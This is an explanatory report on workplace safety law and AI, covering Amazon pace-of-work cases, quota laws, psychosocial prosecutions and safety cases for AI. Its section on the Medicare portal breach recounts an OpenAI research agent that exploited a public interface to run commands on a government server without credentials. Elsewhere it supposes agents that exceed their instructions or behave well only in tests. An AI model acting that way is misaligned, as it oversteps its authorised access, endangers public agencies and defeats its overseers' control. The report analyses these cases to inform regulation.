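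None of the ten cases went to trial. Under OSHA's *Corporate-Wide Stipulation and Settlement Agreement* (2024), the government withdrew its citations at nine sites and kept one, at Waukegan, Illinois, raising its penalty from $15,625 to $145,000. The US Department of Labor said this was over 90% of what OSHA had assessed for ergonomics across all ten cases.

In the surviving citation, OSHA alleged that on one loading dock Amazon had not sufficiently implemented its policies for moving heavy televisions, which included tilting them, using pallet jacks and lifting in teams. The citation does not mention the pace of work or the software that monitors it.

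The settlement also obliges Amazon to run an ergonomics programme across its warehouses under federal jurisdiction. Each site must have a trained ergonomics lead and update its risk assessment every year and whenever a change increases the risk. Workers can raise concerns anonymously. None of these duties limits pick rates. Algorithms appear in the agreement only as a safety measure. Amazon reported introducing software that directs workers to pick and stow items between mid-thigh and shoulder height, where lifting strains the body least.

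The settlement's effect is disputed. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Agrees to Worker Safety Measures to Settle OSHA Probe* (2024), the company said that it did not have to introduce any new measures. Most of the obligations are to "continue" something, which largely supports this claim. But the government can enforce this programme in court, whereas a manager could end a voluntary one at any time to save money. The agreement also lets OSHA inspect the cited sites and see documents about the programme. It lasts two years, to December 2026, unless the parties extend it or end it early.

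### Washington State and the pace of work

Washington's state regulator went much further than OSHA. Washington is one of the American states that enforce safety law themselves, and it has its own version of the general duty. Voters repealed the state's ergonomics rules in 2003, but the state Supreme Court later held by 8 to 1 that the general duty still covers ergonomic hazards, as The Daily Herald's *Court upholds safety rules* reported. The ruling is a useful precedent for software because it means a hazard can still be covered by law after a specific rule against it is repealed.

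Inspectors from the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries went to Amazon's warehouse in Kent in September 2021. They evaluated 12 work processes and found that 10 created a serious hazard, according to the department's *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022). The formal charge, the department's *Citation and Notice of Assessment* (2022), has an item for each of the 10, covering jobs such as unloading, picking and packing. An eleventh item alleges that Amazon pressed people throughout the building to keep up a very high pace without enough time to recover, and that its monitoring and discipline systems were directly connected to muscle and joint injuries.

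That item seems to be the closest any safety regulator has come to penalising algorithmic management as a hazard. It did not depend on whether the systems used AI. The regulator called the violation wilful because it had cited Amazon for similar reasons before. It suggested that Amazon use ergonomic analysis to set the pace of each job and the periods of rest.

The $60,000 fine was trivial for Amazon, and the order to fix the hazards mattered much more. Amazon sued over a later demand that it start making changes before its appeal was over. A federal judge ruled in March 2023 that the demand did not violate Amazon's right to due process, according to GlobeSt's *Federal Court Rules Amazon Can't Delay Warehouse Safety Upgrade* (2023). Washington's law is stricter on this point than Britain's, under which an appeal suspends an improvement notice.

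But the regulator lost the main case in July 2024, when Judge Stephen Pfeifer dismissed all four citations at three sites after months of testimony. Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports that he found Amazon's safety programme robust and was not persuaded that the regulator had linked high injury rates to specific jobs. The regulator objected that it had never prosecuted a case with "even a remotely similar level of injuries". In October, the state's appeals board refused to review the decision. The regulator said it would go to the superior court, but no ruling appears to have restored the citations.

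The ruling shows how hard it is to prove that a particular pace target caused a high injury rate, even for a regulator with its own ergonomists and a full trial to make its case. It does not establish that the pace was safe. The most direct evidence would be each injured worker's pace in the weeks before the injury, compared with the pace of uninjured colleagues in the same job. Warehouse scanners record much of this data, so a future regulator could ask for it at the start of an inspection.

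Washington also cited Amazon over its delivery drivers, and Amazon appealed. The Columbian's *Amazon forced drivers to work at dangerously fast pace, WA regulator says* describes the allegation that drivers at one site had too little time to lift safely or to accept colleagues' help with loading. If so, the company's training in safe lifting could not work, because drivers had no time to follow it. A lack of time may be easier to prove than a link to injuries, since an inspector can time a safe lift and compare it with the time the schedule allows.

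### Quota laws

California took a simpler approach in 2021 when it passed the first American law on warehouse quotas. Employers must tell workers in writing about any quota, including the number of tasks expected per hour and any discipline they could face for missing it. The law also bars quotas that prevent people from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules.

In May 2024 California's Labor Commissioner, who enforces employment law and is separate from the state's safety regulator, issued citations totaling $5,901,700 against two Amazon warehouses. The California Department of Industrial Relations' announcement, *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California's Warehouse Quotas* (2024), attributes the citations to a failure to give written notice. The Commissioner counted 46,697 violations at one warehouse and 12,320 at the other and charged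 $100 for each, according to 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations*.

This is about 40 times the federal penalty, for what looks like a smaller wrong, because the two agencies had to prove different things. The Commissioner only had to establish whether the employer had given each worker a written quota. That required no ergonomists or injury statistics, so the Commissioner could multiply a small fine by a large number of breaches.

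The citations came from a wider campaign. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that the Commissioner's office contacted more than 1,000 employers and gave those breaking the law a chance to correct the violations, but Amazon "declined to engage". An advocacy group counted $7.8 million in fines against five companies and other bodies between September 2023 and mid-2024, according to Athrappully (2024).

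Amazon appealed and said it has no fixed quotas (Fortune, 2024). It told the Commissioner that it evaluates workers against their peers. The Commissioner replied that a quota includes any speed people must work at to avoid discipline. The dispute matters beyond Amazon because if software flags the slowest tenth of each shift, the speed a worker needs to avoid being flagged depends on how fast everyone else works, and nobody can write it down in advance. Athrappully quotes an Amazon worker who was disciplined for missing a target by one point without knowing what the target was.

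If Amazon's argument succeeds, firms could avoid quota laws by replacing numerical quotas with worker rankings, even though rankings may put workers under more pressure. The general duty does not have this gap, because it covers the risk however the software sets the pace of work.

A notice law mostly lets the employer set the pace of work. A warehouse could comply by writing "300 items an hour" on a form and leaving time for breaks. A written quota would still help an inspector, who could start from the employer's own figure instead of reconstructing it from logs. Minnesota, New York, Oregon, Washington and, most recently, Rhode Island have passed similar laws, according to Littler's *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*.

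### Psychosocial cases in Australia

Australian courts have convicted employers for exposing people to psychosocial risks, though not yet for using software that creates them. The best-known case involved Court Services Victoria, which runs the state's courts. In October 2023 a magistrate fined it $379,157 over conditions at the Coroners Court, where staff faced traumatic material, heavy workloads, bullying and conflict over their roles between 2015 and 2018. One employee took her own life. Court Services Victoria pleaded guilty to failing to identify and assess the risks adequately.

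The offence would easily extend to work managed by an algorithm. The prosecutor had to prove only that the employer had not properly looked for a risk it should have managed, not that a particular workload had caused a particular illness. A warehouse operator that never assessed the risks of a pick rate set by an algorithm would be open to the same charge.

A federal case is even closer to algorithmic management. In 2025 a court fined the Department of Defence $188,000 after an air force technician took his own life during a performance management process. The department admitted that it had not given supervisors enough training in the psychosocial risks of these processes. If a performance plan run by a supervisor can be a hazard, automatic warnings from a scanner presumably can be too.

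Both defendants were public bodies that pleaded guilty, so neither case shows how a court would treat a company that fought the charge. The cases were also slow. Court Services Victoria was sentenced five years after the conduct ended, by which time a firm might have replaced its management software several times.

Notices are much quicker. In September 2025 SafeWork NSW used a prohibition notice to temporarily stop the University of Technology Sydney from announcing job cuts, because of the risk of psychological harm to staff. An inspector could use the same power to pause the launch of a harmful rostering system. Employers may reasonably worry about how far this power extends, since almost any unwelcome decision distresses someone.

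In October 2026 SafeWork NSW announced its largest operation on psychosocial hazards, with six weeks of inspections across all industries. Hawkesbury Gazette's *SafeWork NSW launches largest workplace psychological safety operation* (2026) reports that in an earlier round in May and June, inspectors visited more than 200 workplaces and issued more than 80 improvement notices. That is a high rate, even if some workplaces received more than one notice. The new operation includes return visits to check whether those firms complied.

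SafeWork NSW's operation covers excessive workloads, so an inspector could ask about a pick rate or a call-routing agent. But the regulator did not single out software, and complaints are unlikely to lead it to warehouses, because the four industries with the most requests for its help are construction, education, health care and retail.

A change to state law on 1 July 2026 probably helps inspectors more than the operation does. Businesses must now follow the relevant codes of practice or manage the risk at least as well in another way. Previously, the codes served mainly as evidence. *Submission by the Australian Council of Trade Unions* (2025) notes that inspectors in New South Wales and Queensland can issue an improvement notice for failing to comply with a code, and calls for the same rule nationally. An inspector who thinks a pick rate is excessive can therefore rely on the psychosocial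 code without waiting for the delayed duty on digital work systems.

### European cases

European authorities have taken more action over workplace software, mostly under laws other than the general safety duty. In the most relevant case, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million in December 2023 for monitoring workers too intrusively. Workers' scanners flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one or whose scanner was idle for ten minutes or more. The CNIL objected that workers might have to justify even short interruptions. Amazon contested the decision.

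French employers also owe a general safety duty, but the CNIL, France's data protection authority, only had to show that the data were excessive for their purpose, not that any worker had been injured.

French courts have also stopped firms from introducing AI before consulting their staff. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend its new AI tools until it had finished consulting its works council. The company had called the rollout a pilot, but the judge treated it as the start of real use because employees were already working with the tools. The court only had to establish that the rollout began before the consultation ended, so it needed no evidence of harm. Such an order could delay a dangerous system, but the company may go ahead once it has consulted the council, even if the council objects.

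In February 2021, prosecutors in Milan announced €733 million in fines against four food delivery companies, the largest sum under safety law itself. The case mainly concerned the companies' failure to give some 60,000 riders the training, equipment and health checks that workers are entitled to, not the algorithms used to direct their work. The companies may have paid much less, because Italian law lets a firm settle many safety offences for a quarter of the maximum fine once it has fixed the problem.

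### Too few inspectors

Inspections prevent injuries. The best evidence comes from California, where the regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more in the inspected group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. Because selection was random, the inspections probably caused the difference. The study covers conventional hazards, so it cannot show that an inspector would have the same effect on a warehouse pick rate.

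Most workplaces will wait a very long time for an inspection. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, suggests one labour inspector for every 10,000 workers in industrial economies. By OSHA's count, federal and state programmes have had about 1,850 inspectors for 130 million American workers, or one for every 70,000. The European Trade Union Confederation found in 2021 that more than a third of EU countries fell short of the ILO benchmark, and that annual safety inspections had dropped from 2.2 million to 1.7 million since 2010. These comparisons are rough because inspectors in some countries also enforce rules on wages and contracts.

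Specialist inspectors are scarcer. SafeWork NSW added 20 inspectors with psychosocial expertise in 2026, or about one for every 200,000 workers in the state. Psychosocial harm comes up in 20.5% of the requests the regulator receives. The workload is also growing nationally. Safe Work Australia reports that mental health conditions made up 10.5% of serious compensation claims in 2022–23, and that these claims had almost doubled in ten years.

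SafeWork NSW aims to check psychosocial risks on every visit to an organisation with 200 or more workers. This is a sensible way to use general inspectors, since large employers are the most likely to have complex management software. But an inspector who understands bullying may not know what to ask about software that ranks workers, and SafeWork NSW did not announce any software specialists alongside the new recruits.

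SafeWork NSW's record suggests it may be slow to deal with a new hazard. In February 2024 the state's Auditor-General found that the regulator lacked an effective, data-driven approach to emerging risks. It had responded slowly to silica dust from manufactured stone, which causes an incurable lung disease, and it relied on an information system more than 20 years old. Silica was in some ways an easier problem than software, because doctors could diagnose the disease and inspectors could measure the dust. The government has since made SafeWork NSW a standalone regulator, as an independent review had recommended, and the 2026 operation suggests it has become more active.

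The number of inspectors arguably matters less for software than for machines. A chain may run the same rostering system in 300 shops, so one good inspection could improve all of them, whereas 300 unguarded conveyors would each need a visit. A regulator might therefore do better with a small team that examines widely used products than with a few extra inspectors in every region. The federal settlement with Amazon shows that a company-wide remedy is possible, although it did not address the pace of work.

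### Workers as a substitute for inspectors

Health and safety representatives are in the workplace every day, so they hear about problems such as skipped toilet breaks long before a regulator does. In most of Australia they need training before they can issue provisional improvement notices or stop dangerous work, but in Victoria they have these powers as soon as their colleagues elect them.

The power to stop work applies only to a serious risk from immediate or imminent exposure, such as an AI agent that might restart a conveyor while someone is repairing it. A provisional improvement notice is better suited to a pick rate that wears out people's shoulders over several months. Representatives save inspectors time by issuing these notices, but they don't replace inspectors, who may still have to review a notice.

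Studies generally find fewer serious injuries where workers have strong representation. Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl found in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (1995) that British factories with joint safety committees whose worker members were all chosen by unions had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than those where management alone decided on safety. Firms that care about safety may be more willing to set up such committees, so the committees may not account for the whole difference.

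Alison Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, found that unionised American coal mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths than non-union mines. They reported more minor injuries, probably because union members feel safer reporting them. Injury reports could therefore mislead a regulator that uses them to choose its targets, since workers at a site with few reports may be afraid to report.

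These results come from factories and mines with strong unions, where the dangers were mostly visible. No comparable study has tested whether representatives reduce harm from algorithmic management. They could easily be less effective there, because they can't see a change in how software ranks people the way they can see a frayed cable. The factory results would be more likely to apply if representatives had access to the software's settings and an expert to explain them. Couriers and staff at small firms often have no representative.

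The ACTU's larger complaint is that in most of Australia only the regulator can prosecute, so a breach goes unpunished if the regulator lacks the money or the will. New South Wales lets unions bring prosecutions themselves, and courts there can award them part of the fine. Under an earlier version of this right, the bank workers' union prosecuted banks that had not protected staff from armed robbery. A union might prosecute to get a share of the fine or to gain leverage in a pay dispute, but a court still has to convict. A union could also bring a software test case that a cautious regulator would avoid, though after the Washington ruling it would need much better evidence than a high injury rate.

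## AI agents and harms beyond the workforce

The general duty protects the public as well as workers, so it can apply when an AI agent injures a patient, a shopper or a passer-by. It requires a risk to someone's health or safety, a link between that risk and a business's work, and a duty holder whom the local regulator can reach. Losses of privacy, money and jobs mostly don't meet the first requirement. On the known facts, the June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal doesn't meet it either. The duty is also poorly suited to rare disasters, although chemical plants and offshore rigs already face stricter rules that legislators could adapt for AI.

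### The duty to people who are not workers

Section 19(2) of Australia's model Act requires a PCBU to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its work does not put "other persons" at risk. According to the *Explanatory Memorandum* (2010) to the model bill, a person's status is irrelevant, so members of the public have the same claim to protection from work-related harm as employees.

A business owes narrower duties to people outside its workforce than to its own workers. A warehouse must give its pickers training, supervision and toilets, but it only has to protect a visiting lorry driver from the risks its work creates.

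Legislators worried from the start about how much public safety the model laws would cover. The national review that designed the laws drafted a single duty to workers and "any other persons". According to Conventus Law (2016), the drafters split this duty in two only after concerns about its reach. The *Explanatory Memorandum* instead explains the split as a way to emphasise that the duty to workers is primary.

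In a 2016 case summarised by the legal software company LEAP, the New South Wales District Court treated "workers" and "other persons" as mutually exclusive groups, so a contractor's employee who counts as a business's worker cannot also be an "other person". If higher courts agree, a regulator that prosecutes an AI vendor over harm to a call centre's staff will first have to decide whether the vendor influenced or directed their work. If it did, the staff are the vendor's workers for this purpose, and a charge under section 19(2) would fail.

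Section 3 of Britain's 1974 Act similarly requires employers, so far as is reasonably practicable, to conduct their undertaking so that they do not expose people outside their employment to risk.

### How far courts have taken it

British courts have read section 3 broadly. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in the museum's cooling system. The prosecutor did not show that anyone had breathed them in, but the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because a possibility of danger was enough. Australia's drafters cited the case as a guide to section 19.

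The duty can also cover equipment that a business leaves for others to use. In *R v Mara* (1987), a cleaning company let a supermarket's staff use its machines when its cleaners were not there, and a faulty cable electrocuted one of the supermarket's employees. The Court of Appeal held that leaving the machines available was part of how the company conducted its undertaking. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), the House of Lords held that a chemical company's undertaking could include repairs by an independent contractor, whose employee was burned while repairing a tank.

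An employer can breach the duty through bad decisions as well as bad equipment. In 2007 a jury convicted London's Metropolitan Police under section 3 over how the force planned and controlled the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, whom they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. An AI system that gives people wrong information could create a similar kind of danger.

Australia's best-known prosecution over harm to the public followed the deaths of four visitors on a water ride at the Dreamworld theme park in 2016. A court fined the park's operator $3.6 million.

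However, the duty does not cover every risk. In *R v Porter* (2008), the Court of Appeal quashed a headmaster's conviction over a three-year-old who died after jumping from playground steps. It held that the risk must be real, not fanciful or hypothetical, and that ordinary risks of everyday life may not count. If an AI assistant books someone a taxi and the taxi crashes, the assistant's developer has probably exposed them only to the ordinary risk of road travel.

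Regulators use less of this power than the courts allow. In 2016 Australian safety regulators set up a working group on "regulatory scope creep" because they were unsure how far their laws extended into public safety, child protection and sport. SafeWork NSW's draft principles for the group, released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, require a duty holder, a sufficient connection with the state, and a direct link between the incident and the business. SafeWork NSW would also normally stand aside if another agency was responsible and had decided to investigate. For example, it would leave a child's eye injury from a school fight to the education department.

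It was still unclear when safety regulators should investigate incidents only incidental to work, such as those during recreational activities, and the NSW Department of Finance, Services and Innovation later asked for clarification.

### Whether an agent's actions are "work"

Suppose the parcel warehouse's maintenance agent restarts a conveyor when nobody is on shift. A lorry driver who has arrived early is leaning on the belt and breaks an arm. Section 19(2) covers risks from "work carried out as part of the conduct of the business", so the warehouse might argue that no one was working.

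This narrow reading has some support in the text. The model Act defines a worker as a person who carries out work, and software is not a person. The Act does not define "work", but the examples in the *Explanatory Memorandum*, such as jobs under a contract, religious duties and practical training, are all things that people do. A defence lawyer would add that a court should not extend a criminal offence to cover something Parliament did not have in mind.

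On the broader reading, maintaining conveyors is the warehouse's work whether a fitter or a program does it. The *Explanatory Memorandum* also supports this reading, because it says the duties are meant to apply where "processes or things are used for work". A court could also avoid deciding whether software can do work. People at the warehouse chose the agent, gave it control of the conveyor and left it running unattended. Those decisions were plainly work, and they created the risk to the driver.

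The broader reading seems more likely to succeed. Otherwise a firm could avoid the duty by sending the night supervisor home, even though that would make the site more dangerous. *Mara* supports this reading, since the cleaning company was liable for a machine that its own staff were not using. But no court appears to have decided the point for an AI agent.

The answer may not matter for the conveyor. Safe Work Australia's *Guide to the Model Work Health and Safety Act* (2016) describes a separate duty on whoever manages or controls plant at a workplace. This duty protects "any person" and applies whether or not anyone is at work. A warehouse also remains a workplace when it is closed. The dispute therefore matters most for agents that control no machinery, such as one that answers patients' messages overnight. It barely arises in Britain, because section 3 concerns how an employer conducts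 its undertaking and does not mention work.

Liability is harder to determine when an agent goes beyond its instructions, for example if the warehouse tells it to cut the electricity bill and it turns off the ventilation. In *R v Nelson Group Services* (1998), which concerned a careless gas fitter, the English Court of Appeal held that an employee's isolated mistake does not automatically make the employer guilty. The employer can show that it did everything reasonably practicable, for example by training and supervising the fitter.

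A firm could make the same argument about its agent, but would probably find it harder to defend. A firm can leave a fitter to use judgement partly because the fitter's training and experience show that they have it. A firm that gives an agent control of the ventilation could usually, at little cost, have blocked it from switching off the fans.

Workers must take reasonable care not to harm others, and a regulator can prosecute them if they do not. An agent that replaces a worker has no such duty, so all the responsibility falls on the business, its officers and any people still involved.

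Recklessness, one of two grounds for the most serious offence, may also become harder to prove. The law can treat an employee's knowledge as the company's, so a supervisor who ignores a known danger may make the company reckless. If an agent's log records the same danger but no person reads it, the company probably did not know about the risk in the sense that recklessness requires. The other ground is gross negligence, which New South Wales added in 2020 and the model Act now also includes, following Boland's review. Gross negligence does not depend on what the company knew, so a prosecutor could argue that leaving a dangerous agent's log unread was grossly negligent. If that argument failed, the company could still be guilty of a lesser offence, since it ought to have read the log.

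### Hard cases

In the table, Australian law applies and the business is in Australia unless the case shows otherwise.

| Case | Risk to health or safety? | Link to work? | Duty holder within reach? | Does the duty apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An employee must approve hundreds of agent actions a shift | Yes, from strain, and from errors that reach other people | Yes | Yes, the employer | Yes |
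| An agent directs warehouse robots | Yes, from collisions | Yes | Yes, the warehouse and probably the robots' supplier | Yes |
| A hospital's triage agent harms a patient | Yes | Yes | Yes, the hospital | Yes, though a health regulator may take the case |
| A consumer chatbot is linked to a suicide | Yes | Arguable | Often not, if the developer is abroad | Doubtful |
| An OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare data portal | Not on the known facts | Probably | Doubtful | Probably not |
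| A hiring tool is biased | Usually too slight | Yes | Yes, the employer | Rarely |
| Automation makes staff redundant | Yes, but much of it comes after the job ends | Yes | Yes, the employer | Only to how the firm makes the change |

The robots are the easiest case, because they are machines in a workplace and can crush people. The general duty, the duty on whoever controls plant, and the upstream duties on suppliers all call for the same precautions. But even if each robot is safe alone, the agent could send two of them down an aisle where someone is walking, so the warehouse operator has to assess the agent and the robots together.

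The employee who approves the agent's actions is a worker, so the firm's ordinary duty covers any strain from the job. But the firm also relies on this employee to protect everyone else from the agent's errors. An employee who reviews 600 actions in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each. If the agent gets 1% of them wrong, it makes six errors a shift. If fatigue cuts the number the employee catches from five to three, three errors get through instead of one.

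Human approval is an administrative control, near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls, and overloading the reviewer makes it weaker. The firm could block the agent from its most dangerous actions and require approval only for other actions that might hurt someone. If there were 40 of these a shift, the reviewer would have 12 minutes for each.

### Patients and chatbot users

Courts have applied the duty to hospital patients. In 2014 a court fined the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust £200,000 under section 3 after Gillian Astbury, a diabetic patient, died when nurses did not give her insulin. A triage agent that gives low priority to someone having a heart attack creates the same kind of risk, and the hospital cannot avoid the duty by buying the agent from a supplier.

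A hospital whose AI agent is safer than its nurses must still take any other precautions that are reasonably practicable. Suppose nurses wrongly send 5 in every 1,000 urgent patients to the ordinary queue, and the agent sends 3. That is a good reason to use the agent, but not a complete defence. If most of the agent's errors involve patients who speak little English, the hospital could have a nurse check those cases, and the lower average error rate would not excuse its failure to take such a cheap precaution.

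Even when the statutory duty is wide enough to cover a harm, a safety regulator may not bring the case. In England, the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care, has led on serious patient safety cases since 2015. This is sensible, since judging a triage decision needs medical expertise, but it makes the statute a poor guide to who would investigate in practice.

The chatbot case tests whether harm to a user can be linked to work. Suppose a teenager talks to a companion chatbot every night for months, it encourages thoughts of suicide, and the teenager dies. Health includes psychological health, and the developer's staff designed and released the chatbot as part of their work. After *Science Museum*, a prosecutor would need to prove that the chatbot exposed users to a real risk, but not that it caused this death. This is a large advantage over a negligence claim, where the family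 would have to prove causation.

However, the model Act covers hazards that come from work, a workplace or things used for work, and the teenager was at home using a consumer product. If the developer's engineering is enough of a link, then every dangerous toy and kitchen appliance also breaches workplace safety law, and regulators do not treat them that way. SafeWork NSW said in its 2016 draft that consumer regulators might be better placed to deal with equipment that caught fire after its maker had recalled it, if the workplace using it did not know about the recall.

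Product liability seems a better fit than workplace safety duties for harms beyond the workforce. In 2025, a federal judge in a Florida case over a 14-year-old's death let the family pursue a claim that a companion chatbot was a defective product.

The link is much clearer when a business uses a chatbot in its own services. A counselling charity that puts a chatbot on its helpline owes a duty to callers, and an employer that gives staff a wellbeing chatbot owes a duty to its workers.

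### The Medicare portal breach

The agent in this case was an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Its task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, Medicare.

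The agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public interface, without an account or password. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI wrote in its email to the agency that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

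The breach was probably linked to work, because OpenAI found it while reviewing its evaluation and training runs, which are part of an AI developer's business. A risk to health is harder to show, because nobody's treatment is known to have depended on the portal, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor.

A prosecutor could argue, more ambitiously, that the danger lay in the run itself rather than the breach. OpenAI gave an agent without normal safeguards access to the internet, and the agent targeted two health agencies in succession. It might have damaged a hospital's medication records instead. Since the duty concerns possible danger, the prosecutor could ask why OpenAI did not run the agent in isolation. But after *Porter*, a court would want evidence that harm to patients was a real possibility, and targeting a statistics portal is weak evidence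 of that.

Enforcement would be harder still. Some provisions of the model Act can apply beyond a jurisdiction's borders, but according to the *Explanatory Memorandum*, inspectors' powers do not extend to workplaces outside the jurisdiction. An Australian inspector therefore could not enter OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and ask for the agent's logs.

Safety law requires businesses to report incidents much faster than OpenAI did. A business must tell the regulator about a death, serious injury or dangerous incident immediately after becoming aware of it, even if the victim is a member of the public. OpenAI documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it the next day. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email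 arrived.

Safety law did not require a report either, because nobody was hurt and the breach was not a dangerous incident. Safe Work Australia's 2015 list of dangerous incidents included fires, gas leaks, electric shocks and falling objects, but not software failures. The notification rules changed significantly in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Major reforms to the model work health and safety framework*, though each jurisdiction has to adopt the changes itself.

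The government plans new laws to create a regulator and make companies report AI breaches, as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports. The regulator could penalise companies that break mandatory safety obligations or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

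A review by government agencies also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models' harmful conduct. Like the general duty, the offence would use a standard of reasonableness. It would apply directly to developers and would not require a link to work or, apparently, to health. But as the review described it, the offence would apply only after a model had acted harmfully, whereas a business can breach the general duty before anything goes wrong.

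### Privacy, money, discrimination and jobs

The general duty covers a loss of privacy or money only when the loss endangers someone's health or safety. Safety law therefore does not cover an agent's leak of a customer's shopping history. But if an agent gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner, the customer is in physical danger, and the duty could apply to the business that deployed the agent.

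Such an argument might extend to Australia's Robodebt scheme, though regulators have made little use of it. From 2015 the government used an automated method to estimate welfare recipients' incomes and demand repayment of supposed debts, many of which they did not owe. A royal commission in 2023 condemned the scheme and heard from families who linked it to suicides. The government was the duty holder, and its work arguably put recipients' psychological health at risk, but nobody appears to have been prosecuted under safety law for the harm to them.

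Most discrimination also falls outside safety law. A tool that rejects older applicants may be unlawful, but applicants are not yet workers, and rejection does not usually pose a serious risk to health. The discrimination item in the New South Wales Act does not cover them, because it concerns how a business allocates work to its workers. Anti-discrimination law and some AI statutes deal with hiring directly. Safety law would become relevant if the tool picked people who could not do a dangerous job safely, such as tanker drivers with poor eyesight.

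Losing a job can harm a person's health, sometimes badly. But the main duty protects workers "while at work", and the only way to eliminate this risk would be to forbid redundancies, which no safety regulator has the authority to do. The duty does apply to how a firm makes the change. SafeWork NSW relied on that when it temporarily stopped the University of Technology Sydney from announcing job cuts. A firm that let an agent dismiss people by text message in the middle of the night would be taking a similar risk. A firm also has to consider the remaining workers, who may inherit the work that the software cannot do.

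### Rare, large and cross-border harms

Employers learn about ordinary hazards from near misses and injuries at their own sites, but they cannot learn this way about disasters that have never happened. Suppose 300 warehouses use the same agent for a year without a catastrophe. As a rough rule, after *n* trials without an event, one can be 95% confident that its probability is below 3/*n*. The employers can therefore conclude only that the annual risk at each site is probably under 1%, which would still be unacceptably high if a catastrophe could kill hundreds of people.

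Even that figure is too optimistic, because the rule assumes the sites are independent. They all run the same model, so an update or unusual situation could make every copy fail on the same day.

The cost test has a related problem, because a court needs a rough idea of a disaster's probability to say how much a firm should have spent on preventing it. For a new AI system, experts could easily disagree about that probability by a factor of 100. If a disaster would do $10 billion of harm and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $10 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $100,000 a year. The gross disproportion rule favours safety in either case, but the court still needs an estimate of the probability.

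Responsibility is also spread across many firms. If 10,000 firms use an agent that could help to crash a power grid, each contributes a tiny part of the risk and can do little about it. A local inspector who visits one of them will find people using ordinary office software. The developer can do much more, but it may fall outside the upstream duties and may have its offices in another country.

### Safety cases for AI

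Safety law already deals with rare disasters in some industries. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974, and a release of dioxin near Seveso, Italy, in 1976 led to a European directive on major chemical hazards. After 167 people died on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that offshore operators produce a safety case. Australia has similar rules for chemicals. Safe Work Australia's *Guide to the Model Work Health and Safety Regulations* (2016) lists a chapter on "major hazard facilities" alongside chapters on asbestos and mines.

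A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a facility is safe enough to operate. The operator typically has to:

1. identify everything that could cause a major accident, including combinations of smaller failures
2. estimate how likely each accident is and how many people it could hurt
3. show that its controls reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable
4. plan for emergencies
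5. revise the case regularly and before major changes.

The operator has to satisfy a specialist regulator before the plant starts, whereas enforcement usually begins when an inspector finds a fault in an operating plant. The operator has to explain why the disaster will not happen, using evidence such as the failure rates of valves and alarms, and cannot rely on a clean record.

AI researchers have tried to adapt the method. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument that a developer could make: that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. For a warehouse agent, an argument from controls might rest on a physical lock that the agent cannot open. Trustworthiness would be much harder to show, because an agent might behave well in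 tests and differently at work.

The comparison with chemical plants is useful but has clear weaknesses. Chemical rules apply above set quantities of listed substances, which an inspector can weigh, but no agreed quantity makes an AI system a major hazard. Engineers also have decades of data on how valves fail, while an AI model may be only three months old. A refinery stays in one place, whereas a developer can copy a model into thousands of workplaces and change it overnight.

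Preparing a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger, and an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI company under pressure to release a model before its rivals would have at least as much reason to make that assumption.

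It is hard to prove that safety cases prevent disasters, because disasters are too rare for a before-and-after comparison. Safety cases are still a better model for regulating catastrophic AI risk than inspecting individual workplaces, because they put the burden of proof on whoever knows most about the hazard. For AI, that would usually be the developer. Legislators would therefore have to extend the duty to developers, who may not currently have one, and find a way to enforce it against those abroad, perhaps by barring local businesses from using a model until a regulator has accepted its safety case.

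## Safety duties compared with AI-specific statutes

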